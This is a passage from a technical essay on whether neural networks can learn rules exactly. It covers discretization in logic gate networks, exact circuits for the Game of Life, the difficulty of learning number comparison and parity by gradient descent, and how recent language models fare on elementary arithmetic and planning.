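Another approach is to make training resemble the final circuit. *Mind the Gap* (Yousefi, Plesner and colleagues, 2025) tested networks with 12 layers of 256,000 units on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories. In an ordinary soft network, 49.81% of the units, mainly in the early layers, had weights nearly as spread out as before training. The discretization gap was larger in deeper networks.

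Their method adds Gumbel noise, a random number −ln(−ln u) with u uniform between 0 and 1, to each of a unit's 16 scores and selects the gate with the highest total. This makes the chance of selecting each gate equal to its softmax weight. The unit with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 would therefore act as AND in 60% of passes and as OR in the rest. They train with a straight-through estimator, taking the gradient from the soft mixture.

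This reduced the discretization gap by 98% and left no units in the nearly untrained state. Training also reached the ordinary network's best accuracy 4.5 times sooner, although the ordinary network was still improving when it hit its 48-hour limit. Yousefi and colleagues attribute the smaller gap mainly to the noise. They prove that the noise penalizes curvature in the loss, which steers training towards weights where small changes, including those from rounding, have little effect.

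Kim (2026) argues in *Align Forward, Adapt Backward* that the hard choice matters more than the noise. The paper divides the discretization gap into two parts. The selection gap comes from replacing a mixture of gates with a single gate, and the computation gap comes from replacing that soft gate with its Boolean version. If the network's inputs are bits, the computation gap is zero, because each single soft gate then outputs only 0s and 1s.

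To separate the two explanations, Kim trained six-layer networks on black-and-white MNIST images, with and without hard choices and with and without noise. The table shows the largest selection gap during training, in percentage points of accuracy, at the highest softmax temperature he tested. A higher temperature spreads the weights more evenly.

| Output during training | Without noise | With Gumbel noise |
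|---|---|---|
| Mixture of gates | 24 | 40 |
| Single gate | 0 | 1.1 |

Noise increased the gap when the network used mixtures. By the end of training, the gaps for mixtures had fallen to 0.6 and 2.1 points, and at lower temperatures the noise-free mixtures ended with no measurable gap. Yousefi and colleagues had also tested noise without hard choices, and they too found that adding hard choices reduced the gap. The effect of noise alone, however, may depend on the task and the depth of the network.

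Kim's explanation is that a mixture can lower the loss by blending gates that would each do badly alone, as in Gerlach's example. A unit that uses one gate at a time can't do this.

Training with hard choices still needs a suitable temperature, because the gradient depends on the soft weights. The effect of a gate's score on the unit's soft output is proportional to the gate's weight times the gate's output minus the mixture's output. For the unit with weights of 0.6 on AND and 0.4 on OR, the input (1, 0) gives 0.4 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.24 for OR and −0.24 for AND. If the correct output is 1, training raises the score of OR and lowers that of AND. With weights of 0.99 and 0.01, both effects shrink to about 0.01 in magnitude, so training can hardly change the unit's gate.

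A low temperature concentrates the weights in the same way. In Kim's tests, it reduced the accuracy of networks trained with noise and hard choices from about 98% to 51% on black-and-white MNIST, because the gradient reinforced whichever gates the noise selected early. Kim's remedy, CAGE, starts with a high temperature for the gradient and lowers it as the units settle on their gates. With CAGE, accuracy on MNIST varied by at most 0.1 points across the temperatures tested. *Improving Discrete Optimisation Via Decoupled Straight-Through Estimator* (2024) had earlier used a low temperature for the output and a high one for the gradient, and found that its trained networks used the 16 gates more evenly.

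Hard choices can also stop training from finding the right function. *Differentiable Logic Synthesis* (2026) tested several ways of selecting building blocks for Boolean functions. The version with Gumbel noise and hard choices settled early on a wrong selection and stalled at 88.5% accuracy. A soft version reached 100% within 100 steps and could be rounded without loss. It gradually lowered the temperature and repeatedly rescaled the table of selection weights to keep its rows and columns balanced.

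### Freezing the gates before training ends

A compromise is to start training with mixtures and freeze them into discrete gates before training ends, which gives the rest of the network time to adapt. Gerlach compared several schedules on CIFAR-10 with networks that also adjust their wiring. Training lasted 600,000 steps, and freezing could start after 400,000. The table gives the accuracy of the final circuits for the smaller of two networks trained this way.

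| When the gates become discrete | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| After training | 64.63% |
| All together at step 400,000 | 66.41% |
| One by one, when the estimated effect on the loss is favourable | 66.25% |
| One by one, when the unit's uncertainty stops changing | 64.11% |
| In every training pass, using CAGE | 63.32% |

Freezing all the gates at once did about as well as Gerlach's more elaborate method, so choosing when to freeze each gate seems to matter little. CAGE had the lowest accuracy here even though it trains with hard choices throughout. On the larger network, it scored 68.23%, slightly above the 67.67% from rounding after training.

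### Adding layers

An algorithm with many dependent steps may need a deep circuit, but deep logic gate networks are difficult to train. On any given input, half of the 16 gates output 1, so a unit that gives them all equal weight always outputs one half, and no gradient passes through it to earlier layers. With the random starting scores that Petersen and colleagues used, a unit's output typically changes by less than 0.2 per unit change in an input. Along a path through ten such units, the gradient usually shrinks by a factor of more than ten million.

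Later researchers start each unit with most of its weight on copying one input. If 90% of the weight is on "copy a" and the rest is spread evenly, about a third of the gradient remains after ten units. But *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026), published in November, still cites the loss of gradient through stacked soft gates as a reason for its method.

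In *On the Depth Scalability of Logic Gate Networks*, An, Kim and colleagues (2026) combined the copying start with straight-through training. This preserved the gradient, so even the early layers kept learning, but randomly wired networks still got worse as they became deeper.

The remaining problem is the wiring. Each unit feeds two units in the next layer on average, so the number of units it can influence roughly doubles per layer at first. In a network 12,000 units wide, a unit near the input soon affects almost every output. Those outputs require different changes to the unit, so their gradients partly cancel.

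An and colleagues instead connect each unit to the unit directly before it and to one bit of the original image. Each output then has a separate chain of units. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 for networks 12,000 units wide.

| Layers | Random wiring | Separate chains |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50.6% | 53.6% |
| 50 | 50.2% | 56.1% |
| 150 | 47.9% | 56.5% |

In a trained network with 100 layers, 88.4% of the units after the first layer copied the previous value in their chain, and 11.4% combined it with a bit from the image. So each chain works like a one-bit memory that changes occasionally. This design suits image classification, but it could not efficiently carry out an algorithm whose steps combine intermediate results, because the chains never exchange information.

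### Why a zero gap does not mean a correct circuit

The networks in An and colleagues' experiments have no discretization gap, because training already uses the rounded circuit to compute every output. Their best 12,000-unit-wide circuit still misclassifies more than 40% of the CIFAR-10 test images. The gap only compares two versions of the same network, so even a circuit whose gates all output 0 during and after training has no gap.

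The soft network and the rounded circuit can disagree even when the gap in accuracy between them is zero. If the soft network is wrong on 100 test inputs and the circuit is wrong on a different 100, they have the same accuracy but disagree on 200 inputs. Comparing their answers one by one would reveal this, but only for the inputs tested.

A discrete optimality gap of zero is a stronger property, but it doesn't guarantee exactness, because the best circuit with a given number of gates and a given wiring may be unable to compute the function. Measuring the gap also requires knowing the loss of the best discrete network, and searching for that network is infeasible. A network with six layers of 64,000 units each has about 10^462,000 possible choices of gates.

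Most of these experiments also use photographs or handwriting, which have no precise rule to compare a circuit with. They measure how much rounding reduces accuracy, but they can't show whether training finds an exact algorithm.

### An exact circuit for the Game of Life

Conway's Game of Life has such a rule. The game uses a grid of cells, each either alive or dead. At every step, a living cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. All other cells are dead in the next step. In *Differentiable Logic Cellular Automata*, Miotti, Niklasson and colleagues (2025) at Google trained a logic gate network to compute a cell's next state from its current state and those of its neighbours.

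The rule depends on nine bits, so it has 2^9 = 512 possible inputs. The researchers trained the network on all of them with squared loss and rounded it by keeping the most heavily weighted gates. The resulting circuit reproduced the rule perfectly. It had 3,199 gates, of which 336 did something other than copy an input.

The circuit needed to get all 512 patterns right. Only 140 of them lead to a living cell, so a circuit that always outputs "dead" is right on 73%. Even a circuit that fails on only one pattern, and so scores 99.8%, would get about 20 cells wrong in the first step on a random grid of 10,000 cells, if each cell is equally likely to be alive or dead. Those errors could then alter neighbouring cells in later steps.

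Because the circuit is correct on every pattern, it is exact on grids of any size and for any number of steps, as long as the grid's edges follow the same convention. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova made the same kind of argument for shortest paths, after checking every combination of their network's discrete states.

This result shows that gradient training can find an exact circuit and that rounding can preserve it. The training set contained every possible input, so the result is not evidence that a network can infer a rule from incomplete examples. Proving that a circuit with many more input bits is correct requires software that analyzes the gates directly.

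Miotti and colleagues also trained a network to turn a random grid of 16 by 16 cells into a checkerboard within 20 steps. The loss depended only on the final grid, not on the intermediate steps. Each cell had eight bits of memory. Once the gates were rounded and the unused ones removed, the whole procedure needed just five gates. It also produced the pattern on a larger grid when given more steps, and repaired the pattern after the researchers disabled some cells and later switched them back on.

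These tests do not prove that the checkerboard circuit always works. Its five gates read at most ten bits in total, so it is possible to list every input and output for a single step. But the task specifies the pattern after 20 steps, and the 16 by 16 grid has 2^2048 possible starting states, too many to test one by one. Checking the local rule was enough for the Game of Life because that task specified only the local rule.

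## Comparing two numbers: why examples do not pin down the exact rule

The Game of Life circuit could learn from every possible input. Most tasks have far too many inputs for that, so a network has to learn from a sample, and several rules may fit the sample equally well. György and colleagues show how serious this problem can be even in a task as simple as deciding which of two numbers is larger.

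### The average input and the worst one

Let ℓ(x) be 1 if a network gets input x wrong and 0 if it gets x right. Ordinary training aims to reduce

average loss = the sum of P(x) × ℓ(x) over all inputs x

where P(x) is the probability that x comes up. An exact network must instead have zero

worst-input loss = the largest ℓ(x) over all valid inputs x.

If the network fails on even one input, its worst-input loss is 1. This is also the highest average loss that any choice of P could give, since P could put all its weight on that input. György and colleagues take the idea of exact learning from Dana Angluin, who introduced it in 1988.

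In the example, the input is a pair of m-bit numbers, and the two candidate rules are "left is at least right" and "left is greater than right". Both rules are linear. If each bit of the left number has a weight equal to its place value (1, 2, 4 and so on), and each bit of the right number has the negative of its place value, the weighted sum is left minus right. The first rule outputs yes if the sum is above −½, and the second if it is above ½.

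The rules disagree only when the two numbers are equal. There are 2^m ties among the 2^(2m) pairs of m-bit numbers, so a random pair is a tie with probability 2^(−m). That is 1 in 1,024 for ten bits and about 1 in 4.3 billion for 32 bits. A network that learned the wrong rule for 32-bit numbers would pass a test on a million random pairs 99.98% of the time. It could still fail often in use, because ties are much more common among prices, exam marks and vote counts than among random numbers.

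### How many random examples it takes

Suppose a learner knows that one of these two rules is right and receives n random pairs with their answers. If none of the pairs is a tie, both rules give the same answers on all of them. The learner then has no information about which rule produced the answers, and whatever rule it outputs must differ from at least one of the two.

Let p be the probability of a tie. The chance of seeing no ties in n examples is (1 − p)^n, which is at least 1 − np. The learner's chances of failing on the two rules therefore add up to at least 1 − np, so the larger is at least (1 − np)/2. If n is at most 1/(2p), the learner fails on at least one of the rules with probability at least 1/4.

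With p = 2^(−m), this bound is 2^(m−1) examples, which is 512 for 10 bits and about 2.1 billion for 32 bits. Each extra bit doubles the bound, whereas the number of examples needed to bring the average error below 1% grows only a little faster than the number of bits.

Every pair is equally likely to appear and about half the answers are yes, so a skewed sample does not explain the difficulty. György and colleagues also give a more extreme case, in which one rule outputs 1 only when every bit is 0 and the other never outputs 1. These rules differ on a single input, so with 100 bits a learner needs roughly as many examples as there are possible inputs, about 10^30, to tell them apart.

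### Learners that cannot prefer one rule

The bound shows that every learner fails on one of the two rules, but someone who wants "at least" may not care about failures on "greater than". A program that always returns "at least", whatever its training data, would give them the right rule without any examples. György and colleagues prove a second theorem for learners whose symmetries prevent them from favouring either rule.

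A learner has label symmetry if swapping yes and no throughout the training data also swaps its predictions. It has variable symmetry if reordering the input positions in every example produces the same network with its inputs reordered. Swapping the answers turns "left is at least right" into "left is less than right". Swapping the two numbers then turns that into "right is less than left", which is the same as "left is greater than right". A learner with both symmetries therefore has the same chance of failing on "at least" as on "greater than", and with fewer than 2^(m−1) random pairs that chance is at least a quarter.

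Fully connected networks have both symmetries when gradient descent starts from suitably random weights. Transformers distinguish between input positions, so they lack variable symmetry, but a transformer with random starting weights has no built-in difference between the tokens 0 and 1. Swapping every 0 with every 1 reverses the order of the numbers, and swapping the answers as well again turns one rule into the other. A language model that has already learned about numbers no longer has this symmetry, so the theorem does not limit what it can learn from new examples.

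### Why the widest margin can be wrong

If one setting of a linear classifier's weights gets every training example right, many other settings do too. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that gradient descent tends towards the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training examples on either side. The result applies to cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for classifiers, which keeps falling as the classifier becomes more confident in the right answers. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) explains that this preference for wide margins usually helps, because classifiers that have them tend to do well on new examples from the same source.

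For comparing numbers, however, the exact rule has a very narrow margin. Its boundary must pass between ties, where the answer is yes, and pairs whose left number is smaller by one, where the answer is no. With ten-bit numbers, each input is a corner of a 20-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, and the exact rule's margin is at most 0.0006. If the training set lacks certain pairs, another rule will fit it with a wider margin.

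The most important pair is 511 and 512, the only near miss in which the leading bits differ. If the training set contains all 1,024 ties and every near miss except this one, the two leading bits match in every example, so the maximum-margin classifier gives them no weight. It therefore classifies 0 as at least 512 and is wrong on a quarter of all pairs, even though it was trained on 2,046 of the 2,047 examples closest to the boundary.

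György and colleagues trained maximum-margin classifiers on examples drawn at random from those closest to the boundary. The number of examples needed to learn the exact rule still grew exponentially with m. The missing pair helps explain this. With ten bits, a random draw has a 1 in 2,047 chance of finding it, and each further bit roughly halves that chance.

Gradient descent also approaches the maximum-margin classifier very slowly. As the network becomes more confident, the gradient shrinks, and the weights grow only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps. The error in their direction shrinks as one over that logarithm, so halving it requires squaring the number of steps, from a thousand to a million and then to a trillion. When György and colleagues simulated training on a small set whose maximum-margin classifier is exact, they needed an exponential time scale to plot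 the progress. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and colleagues, 2018) proves that, for linear models with a similar loss, taking larger steps to compensate for the shrinking gradient improves the rate to log(t)/√t after t steps. It is not known whether such steps would help large language models.

Training can even move a network away from an exact solution. The earlier example of transformers that failed on reasoning questions drawn in a new way comes from *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (2022). In a talk on that work, *Symbolic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2024), Van den Broeck reported that a network starting with weights that carry out the reasoning algorithm perfectly "un-learned" the algorithm with further training. The slides include no figures, and the researchers reported that they do not understand the cause.

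György and colleagues suggest that the loss is the cause. Cross-entropy falls as the classifier becomes more confident in correct answers, so training keeps moving the weights towards the maximum-margin classifier for the training set, even if that classifier is not exact. A loss that counted mistakes would already be zero and would not move the weights any further, but it has no useful gradient for training. This explanation fits the linear example, though they did not test it on the transformer.

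### Choosing the examples

A teacher who knows the rule can choose much better examples than random sampling provides. György and colleagues prove that for any linear rule on d bits, some set of at most 2d + 2 examples makes the maximum-margin classifier exact. Two ten-bit numbers have 20 bits in total, so 42 of the more than one million possible pairs are enough. For two 32-bit numbers, 130 pairs are enough.

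The proof starts with the maximum-margin classifier for the complete set of inputs. Its weights are a combination of differences, each between a yes example and a no example that lie exactly on the margin. By Carathéodory's theorem, d + 1 of these differences suffice, so the combination needs at most 2d + 2 examples.

For "left is at least right", even fewer examples are enough. The table gives seven for three-bit numbers. Each pair's score is a constant plus the weights of the left number's 1 bits, minus the weights of the right number's 1 bits. The maximum-margin classifier has the smallest weights that give every yes example a score of at least 1 and every no example a score of at most −1.

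| Left | Right | Answer | What the example adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Yes | The constant must be at least 1 |
| 0 | 1 | No | The right number's 1s bit needs a weight of at least 2 |
| 1 | 1 | Yes | The left number's 1s bit needs at least 2 |
| 1 | 2 | No | The right number's 2s bit needs at least 4 |
| 2 | 2 | Yes | The left number's 2s bit needs at least 4 |
| 3 | 4 | No | The right number's 4s bit needs at least 8 |
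| 4 | 4 | Yes | The left number's 4s bit needs at least 8 |

The smallest weights that meet all seven requirements give a score of 2 × (left − right) + 1, which is positive exactly when left is at least right. The same pattern requires 21 examples for ten-bit numbers and 65 for 32-bit numbers.

A teaching set like this must suit both the rule and the learner. György and colleagues expect that the same few examples would work very badly for a network with several layers, and that finding a minimal set for a powerful learner may be infeasible. For very wide two-layer networks, the templates that Back de Luca and colleagues used for addition serve a similar purpose. Their approach also covers multiplication and an instruction called "subtract and branch if negative", which can be used to build any computer program.

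In Angluin's original model, the learner can instead request the answer for a particular input, or propose a rule and receive a counterexample if the rule is wrong. If the two comparison rules are the only candidates, asking about a single tie would show which one is correct.

### Does AI need exact learning?

Based on these results, György and colleagues argue more broadly that researchers should make correctness on every input an explicit goal, because deduction leaves no room for error and training for good average performance does not aim for that reliability. The theorems support part of this argument by showing that collecting more random examples can be a hopeless way to learn an exact rule. They do not show that current AI training must fail, because developers can also choose their examples and teach intermediate steps, both of which György and colleagues recommend.

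One objection is that existing methods keep improving and may eventually remove all the mistakes that matter. György and colleagues accept that this could happen, perhaps because developers gradually assemble a teaching set without intending to. They reply that even very rare errors are unacceptable when an AI system can cause a catastrophe. But this makes exactness essential only where a single error could cause a catastrophe and nothing else would catch it. For many other uses, a known and sufficiently low error rate would be enough.

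Another objection is that nobody could confirm a network is exact when there are too many inputs to test. György and colleagues answer that formal verification may help, and that designers can choose networks that are easier to verify. They add that exactness is worth aiming for even where nobody can verify it yet.

### The evidence from language models

In 2025, György and colleagues could cite many elementary failures by language models. One involved the question of how many sisters Alice's brother has if Alice has four sisters and one brother. The answer is five, because Alice is also his sister. *Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) lists GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus among the models that did badly on it. György and colleagues also cited a travel-planning test on which GPT-4 succeeded 0.6% of the time. They acknowledged that newer models often fixed such problems, but expected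 people to keep finding others of the same kind.

The evidence on planning is out of date. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, 2025) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360 newly created tasks, while the best conventional planning program solved 234. GPT-3.5 had solved none. In *SafeGen-LLM* (2026), GPT-5.2 solved all 48 problems in Blocksworld, a classic block-stacking test, while two conventional planners solved only 46% and 27% of them within five minutes.

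Other planning tasks remain difficult. *MindTopo* (2026) tests reasoning about topology, which concerns how things connect rather than their exact shapes. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 82% of the easy planning tasks but only 18% of the hard ones. People succeeded on 99.87% of the easy tasks.

For arithmetic, *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (Sato, 2026) measured something close to exactness, the "zero-error horizon", which is the largest size up to which a model answers every possible question correctly. When GPT-5.2 had to reply with just the answer, it got every product of two numbers up to 126 right, then gave 10,314 for 127 × 82 instead of 10,414. It also gave the wrong parity (whether the number of 1s is odd or even) for 11000.

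Models with the same average accuracy can have different horizons. Two versions of the open model Qwen2.5 both scored 98.6% on products up to 99 × 99, but one had a horizon of 33 and the other 42. The horizon also depends on how the question is worded. Across five phrasings, the horizon of a smaller version ranged from 9 to 15, so exhaustive testing with one prompt does not guarantee the same results with another.

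Models do much better when they can reason before answering. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on groups of four similar questions that are easy for people but that at least one earlier model had got wrong. They calculated how often a model would get all four questions right on four attempts each. GPT-6.2 Astra, without tools, did this for 98.3% of the mathematical and algorithmic groups and 92.4% of all groups. Across all the models, 73% of wrong answers came from misreading images rather than from faulty deduction.

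György and colleagues were right that new elementary failures would appear, but they have become much rarer in text. The remaining disagreement is about the last few errors. Even a perfect score on the 40 mathematical and algorithmic groups would not rule them out.

### Exactness from outside the weights

A network can write out intermediate steps instead of producing the whole answer in one pass, and each step can follow a much simpler rule than the complete task. Kelly and colleagues found that reducing Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low lowered its score on mathematical and algorithmic groups from 97.5% to 55.1%. Tsilivis (2025) proves for a simplified model that a modest share of step-by-step demonstrations can make parity efficiently learnable.

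György and colleagues tested this reply themselves. They trained a transformer on logic problems, either with answers alone or with a written derivation that adds one new fact at a time. With derivations, its accuracy on 2,048 test problems was 100% for problems generated the same way as the training set and 99.9%, or about two wrong answers, for problems generated another way. This was a large improvement over training with answers alone.

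Tools can supply exact operations. A calculator multiplies without error, though Sato points out that a model may not use it or may mishandle the result. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), language models translate a planning problem into a formal language, and a planning program solves it. With GPT-5.4, this method solved every problem in three of four sets and more than 90% in the fourth, far better than the model alone. Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 97% with or without the method.

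Proof checkers offer a stronger guarantee, because they reject any proof with an invalid step. A network that proposes invalid proofs wastes time, but the checker won't accept them. György and colleagues agree that this works when the problem is already in symbolic form. When it starts in ordinary language, the translation must also be correct, and they cite a system from early 2025 that translated only 46% of unfamiliar problems correctly. That figure is a poor guide to current models, and Kelly and colleagues list a formalization of the generalized Riemann hypothesis in the proof language Lean among AI's recent achievements. But a checker can't verify that a formal statement means what the person intended. Mathematicians can read the statement of an important theorem carefully, but nobody is likely to do that for every question about tax or insurance.

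The same gap exists for comparing numbers. A model can write code with the operator >=, and the computer will then apply "at least" correctly to every pair, but the model still has to choose between >= and >. If a shop offers free delivery on orders "over $50", the right choice depends on whether an order of exactly $50 qualifies, and the shop's past orders may not include one.

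## Parity: a rule that networks can hold and gradients seldom find

The parity of a set of bits is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. In the standard learning problem, each input has n bits, the answer is the parity of some of them, and the learner must work out from examples which bits count. Comparing two numbers was hard to learn because two candidate rules gave the same answer on nearly every input. Two different parities, by contrast, disagree on half of all inputs, so a few random examples are enough to tell them apart. But gradient descent usually makes very poor use of those examples.

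### An exact network

Let s be the number of ones among k chosen bits. The network needs a function of s that is 0 at every even number and 1 at every odd number. A zigzag line has this property, and k ReLU units can produce it:

parity = ReLU(s) − 2 ReLU(s − 1) + 2 ReLU(s − 2) − … ± 2 ReLU(s − k + 1)

The table shows the four terms for four bits.

| Ones | ReLU(s) | −2 ReLU(s − 1) | +2 ReLU(s − 2) | −2 ReLU(s − 3) | Output |
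|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | −4 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | −6 | 4 | −2 | 0 |

The zigzag's slope is always 1 or −1, so an error in s causes an equally large error in the output. As with shortest distances, rounding can correct a 1% error only for counts below 50.

### Why the gradient barely depends on the target

The argument is simpler if we write 0 as +1 and 1 as −1. The parity is then the product of the chosen bits. If we multiply two different parities, the bits they share cancel, leaving the product of the bits that appear in only one. This product is +1 as often as −1, so its average is zero and the two parities are uncorrelated. A learner that has identified nine of the ten relevant bits and answers with their parity is therefore right half the time, the same as guessing.

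Now let p(x) be a network's output, h(x) the target parity and g(x) the list of the output's derivatives with respect to the weights. If the loss is the average of ½(p(x) − h(x))², its gradient is

average of p(x)g(x) − average of h(x)g(x)

Only the second term depends on the target. For a single weight with derivative g_j(x), this term is the correlation between g_j and h. There are 2^n possible parities, and because they are uncorrelated, they behave like perpendicular directions of length 1. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squares of g_j's correlations with all of them add up to at most the average of g_j². The mean squared correlation over all possible targets is therefore at most that average divided by 2^n. Summing over the weights gives the bound that Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, proved:

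variance of the gradient across targets ≤ G²/2^n

Here G² is an upper limit on the average squared length of g. The part of the gradient that depends on the target therefore has a typical size of at most G/2^(n/2), which is about G/33,000 for 30 bits and G/10^15 for 100 bits. The bound holds for every architecture, so a larger network helps only if it makes G enormous. Using more data per step also helps little. Averaging over B random examples leaves a sampling error of roughly G/√B, so B has to be about 2^n, the number of possible inputs, before the error is as small as the signal.

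Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer of 10n ReLU units, more than enough to represent any parity of n bits. At about 30 bits, accuracy stayed at chance throughout training.

Their bound is closely related to a 1998 result by Michael Kearns, who analysed learners that never see individual examples and can only request averages over them, such as how often the third bit equals the answer. A gradient is a list of such averages. Each reply to one of these statistical queries may be wrong by up to a tolerance τ. By the same use of Pythagoras's theorem, a query can have a correlation above τ with at most 1/τ² parities. For every other parity, a reply of zero correlation is within the tolerance, so one query rules out at most 1/τ² candidates. With 100 bits and a tolerance of 0.001, finding the target can take about 10^24 queries.

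### Solving for the bits directly

An algorithm that looks at individual examples can find the target easily. Let v_i be 1 if bit i counts and 0 if it does not. Each example is then a linear equation in the unknown v's, in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. Suppose there are three bits and the examples are 110 with answer 1, 011 with answer 1 and 111 with answer 0. The equations are

v₁ + v₂ = 1, v₂ + v₃ = 1, v₁ + v₂ + v₃ = 0

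Subtracting the first equation from the third gives v₃ = 1. The second equation then gives v₂ = 0 and the first gives v₁ = 1, so the answer is the parity of the first and third bits.

This is Gaussian elimination, the method schools teach for solving simultaneous equations. It needs n independent equations, and n + 10 random examples will include that many with a probability above 99.9%. For 100 bits, that means 110 examples and on the order of a million steps. The solution is exact on every input. However, a single wrong answer among the examples can change the whole solution. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) notes that researchers believe parities are hard for any algorithm to learn when even a small share of the answers are wrong, and that several encryption schemes depend on this difficulty.

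### What small batches make possible

The hardness argument applies to averages over many examples, but the gradient from a single example can reveal the whole example. Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, use this to prove that gradient descent on one example at a time can learn anything that any efficient algorithm can learn from examples, including parities. They construct a network whose weight updates carry out the steps of another learning algorithm, such as Gaussian elimination. The network's starting weights do not depend on the target parity.

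*On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (Abbe, Kamath et al., 2021) extends this to larger batches. In a batch of b examples, each contributes 1/b of the average gradient, so the gradient must be precise enough to show the effect of a single example. If the program rounds gradients to multiples of ρ, gradient descent can simulate any learner as long as bρ is below 1/8. When b is much larger than log(n)/ρ², gradient descent can do no more than statistical-query methods can. With ρ = 0.001, the simulation works for batches of up to 124 examples, and the statistical-query limit applies to batches well beyond several million.

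Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic is much more precise than that, so imitation is possible in most practical training. Networks still fail on 30-bit parities because their architecture and random starting weights do not contain a program for solving equations. The universality theorem therefore gives little reason to expect ordinary networks to learn parities, but it does show that any proof that gradient descent cannot learn them must restrict the network, the starting weights or the precision.

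### Sparse parities and the long plateau

If the target is known to depend on only k bits, there are far fewer candidates. With n = 50 and k = 3, there are 19,600, and the same bound allows the target-dependent part of the gradient to be as large as G/140, which is small but usable.

Barak and colleagues trained many kinds of network to compute the parity of k bits out of n, where k was two, three or four and n was at most 30. With a suitable learning rate, every kind got all 8,192 test inputs right within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of its runs. The number of steps grew roughly as n raised to a multiple of k, which is close to the limit for statistical queries, but it grew faster on larger problems.

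In most of these runs, accuracy stayed near chance for a long time and then rose abruptly. The timing did not fit a random search, although the abrupt rise made it look like one. A random search is more likely to end on its first try than on any later one, but none of a million training runs succeeded early. The time to success also depended mainly on the starting weights and hardly at all on which training examples were drawn.

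During the plateau, the gradient of a ReLU unit's weight on bit i depends on how well the unit's on-off pattern correlates with h(x) times x_i. This product is a parity of k − 1 bits if bit i is one of the k relevant bits, because multiplying by x_i removes it, and a parity of k + 1 bits otherwise. On-off patterns usually correlate more strongly with smaller parities, so the relevant weights receive slightly larger gradients. This difference builds up over many steps before it visibly affects accuracy, so a network can be learning even while its loss curve is flat.

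### Failing even when every bit counts

The bound of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues averages over all possible targets, so it does not show that any particular parity is hard. In practice, though, ordinary networks have trouble even with the parity of all n bits.

Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, explain why gradient training seldom finds parities in networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. They prove that, for almost all random weights, a unit's correlation with a parity of k bits shrinks exponentially with k. Some special weights give a much larger correlation, which can be as large as about 1/√k when the weights are all equal, but random starting weights are almost never near such a point. When training adds random noise at each step, the weights drift randomly, and after any feasible number of steps the network's correlation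 with the target parity is below e^(−k/18).

The theorem uses a simplified loss and applies only to very large parities. For a network of 1,000 units, a million steps and noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, k has to be about 1,500. Experiments show the same difficulty at much smaller sizes. Peri, Febbe and Fanelli (2026) prove in *Spectral Higher-Order Neural Networks Have Sharp Expressivity Bounds* that n ReLU units are enough to compute the parity of n bits exactly. They then trained networks with 10 and 16 units on parities of up to 17 bits. Training did not find the exact solution for 10 bits with 10 units, or for 16 bits with 16 units. The training set contained every possible input, so missing examples cannot explain the failure.

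Their alternative network multiplies pairs of values instead of using ReLU units, which suits parity because parity is a product. A three-layer version can represent products of at most four inputs. After training, its accuracy was perfect for up to four inputs and at chance for more.

An experiment from October 2026 gives a similar result for logic gate networks, whose units are soft mixtures of Boolean gates. In *Predicate Neuron*, Konstantoulas, Loi and Sgarbas (2026) set every gate in such a network to XOR, and the network computed the parity of 20 bits without error. When they instead trained logic gate networks by gradient descent, none converged to a correct set of gates at any learning rate. The best settled at a mean squared error of exactly 0.25, the error of a network that always outputs one half.

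The soft gates suggest why. With bits written as +1 and −1, let c be the coefficient of ab in a soft gate's output. The magnitude of c is 1 for XOR, 1/2 for AND and OR, and 0 for a gate that copies one input. Suppose 19 gates form a tree that uses each of the 20 bits once. In the tree's output, the coefficient of the product of all 20 bits is the product of the 19 values of c. Changing one gate therefore changes this coefficient in proportion to the product of the other 18 values. If each of those is 0.2, their product is about 3 × 10^−13, so a gate receives almost no signal to become XOR until nearly all the others are XOR.

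*Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) proves a related result for tree-shaped tensor networks, which can also represent parity exactly. The theorem shows that the loss has no bad local minima of the kind it considers, so a downhill path always exists. But from one half-learned state, every such path has order at least n/2, so the loss is extremely flat at the start of the path.

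Konstantoulas and colleagues propose a new unit that did learn the 20-bit parity. It uses a single trainable number to select from only AND, OR and XOR, and it applies the selected gate as a hard operation for part of training. With a learning rate of 0.1, it reached zero loss in about 15,000 steps. Lower rates took much longer and produced large jumps in the loss, so training may have been closer to a search among gate settings than to steady descent. The failure of ordinary logic gate networks is also a result from one group, and better starting weights might change it.

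### Why exact transformers are fragile

Transformers have a further problem with parity. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) traces it to parity's high average sensitivity. A function's average sensitivity is the number of bits that would change the answer if flipped alone, averaged over all inputs. For 100 bits, parity has an average sensitivity of 100, because every flip changes the answer. Majority, which asks whether more than half the bits are 1, has an average sensitivity of about 8, because a flip matters only when the numbers of 0s and 1s are nearly equal. A function that returns the first bit has an average sensitivity of 1.

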